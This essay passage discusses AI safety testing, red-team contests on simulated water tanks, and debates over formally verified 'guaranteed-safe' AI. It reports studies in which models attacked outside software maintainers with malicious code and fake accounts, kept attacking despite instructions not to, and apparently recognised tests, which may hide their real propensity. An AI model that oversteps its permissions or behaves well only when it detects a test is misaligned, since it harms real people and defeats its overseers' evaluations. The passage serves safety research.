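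There is little evidence on whether AI systems would coordinate with each other. Anthropic investigated several earlier security incidents and reported that each involved a single copy of its model Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. To test the danger to a whole network, organisers could let a red team control all 100 tanks at once and add a loss of pressure to the list of harms.

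### What tests reveal about propensity

The remaining difference is that a misaligned system may behave well because it recognises a test, whereas a red team's controller does this only if the team designed it to. The best recent evidence on the propensity of real AI systems to do this unprompted comes from cybersecurity.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several of them a cybersecurity puzzle, with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment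 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had asked the model to attack outsiders, so these runs are evidence about its propensity to misbehave, which a red team's success does not provide.

AISI then tested eight models on 100 simulated puzzles. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

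| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often. But they were much more likely to suspect that the puzzle was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognising such tests.

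The attack rate in tests can't by itself show how often a model would attack in real use. Suppose one model attacks in 20% of the cases it believes are real and never attacks in a test it recognises. If it recognises 95% of tests, it will attack in 1% of them. A second model that attacks in 1% of all cases, real or test, would get the same score, although the first would attack 20 times as often in real use.

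Low rates can also reflect a lack of ability. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles rather than scope or harm, so its 0% is weak evidence that it was unwilling. High rates can mislead too. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated, and it might have acted differently on the real internet. Its attacks were still outside its instructions, and UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) treats the increase over earlier OpenAI models as its main finding.

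Asking a model about its intentions doesn't solve the problem. The AISI team recreated the July incident in simulation and added 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, the model generally said that an attack would harm a real person, yet it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

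Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task, rather than pursuing a hidden aim. If misalignment usually takes this form, a misaligned tank controller would exploit flaws that help it save electricity and might not try to flood the town. A red team looking for the worst possible flood could overlook a small flaw that such a controller would use every day.

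Other tests measure propensity directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four frontier models working as coding assistants on safety research and found no confirmed case. The organisers of a gatekeeper contest could run a similar test alongside the match by asking an AI system to run the tank as cheaply as possible and planting a flaw that lets it save money by overfilling the tank slightly. How often the system used the flaw would be some evidence about its propensity to misbehave, with the same doubt about whether it had recognised the test.

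### What a specification can cover

All of this assumes that someone can write the specification. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI think people can do this for many important uses. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that proofs can constrain even an AI far more intelligent than any person, because no amount of intelligence lets it do what is mathematically impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar case in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

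Dalrymple also explains in his founding thesis why he wanted something stronger than tests. Testing a model on a finite set of questions gives little confidence about how it would answer others, and human red teams can't try everything. He wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family of starting conditions, as the tank's guarantee covers every level from 1.0 to 4.0 m.

Critics accept that such a guarantee would hold, but doubt that it would cover the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is sceptical that anyone can specify and model the relevant parts of the world well enough. The difficulty is greatest in three areas:

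- **Persuasion.** A rule that no message may talk someone into hurting other people needs a world model that predicts how each reader will react.
- **Biology.** A rule that no new molecule may cause an epidemic needs a model of its effects on cells, bodies and whole populations.
- **Open-ended software.** An AI agent that can write and run any program has no fixed list of actions to check, and no general method can decide what every possible program will do.

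The software objection has the best answer, which is that a gatekeeper can refuse any program that comes without a proof, so it doesn't have to decide what every program will do. It will then refuse many harmless programs, as sound checkers usually do. But someone still has to define harm for a program that sends emails or trades shares, and that again means accounting for the program's effects on people.

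For persuasion and biology, supporters can avoid some of the difficulty by restricting what the AI system may output. A tank controller that can send only a number between 0 and 0.10 has almost no opportunity to persuade anyone. This works for control systems, but not for a chatbot or a research assistant, whose value lies in producing text and ideas that nobody listed in advance. Dalrymple accepted a large loss of this kind. In his thesis, he aimed for safe systems that would deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, and he hoped this would be enough for countries to agree to wait for the rest.

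Supporters also want less absolute specifications. Ammann suggests limiting how much an AI system can raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For a new medicine, this would mean limiting the additional risk to patients instead of requiring an impossible promise that none will ever be harmed. However, the gatekeeper would still need a biological model good enough to calculate that risk. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable, so Ammann's programme is looking for fair ways to combine their preferences.

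Another option is to let the verifier consult human judgement where no formula exists. According to Chen and colleagues, classical interactive proofs require a computation with an exact mathematical definition, and earlier researchers proved that no efficient method works for every computation that relies on outside judgements. Chen and colleagues' proofs work if the result is robust, meaning that it wouldn't change if a small share of the human answers did. If up to 1% of the answers could change without affecting the result, the verifier would need to check roughly 100 of them instead of many thousands. But a verdict that depends on one dangerous sentence in a long document isn't robust.

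The critics are probably right about persuasion and most of biology for now, but the supporters have a good case for machines with limited outputs and well-understood physics, and a contest can test it. Contests with tanks would show whether a gatekeeper can withstand attack when the physics is simple. Drones would add noise, fast timing and damage to the machine itself. A power grid would be closer to the disputed area, because its equations describe voltages and currents well but not how millions of customers respond to a price change.

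Contests could also partly test the software objection, for example with a verified broker that restricts an AI agent's tools and files. Organisers could automatically score a breach whenever the agent reaches a forbidden file, but they could not score harm from an email this way.

Neither the blue team nor the referee could handle persuasion or biology. The referee needs an independent simulation that recognises harm, which nobody can write for the contest if they can't write one for the gatekeeper. Success with water tanks and drones would therefore not answer Dickson's main objection. Repeated failure would strengthen it, because a team that can't list the ways to damage a water tank is unlikely to be able to list the ways to harm a person.
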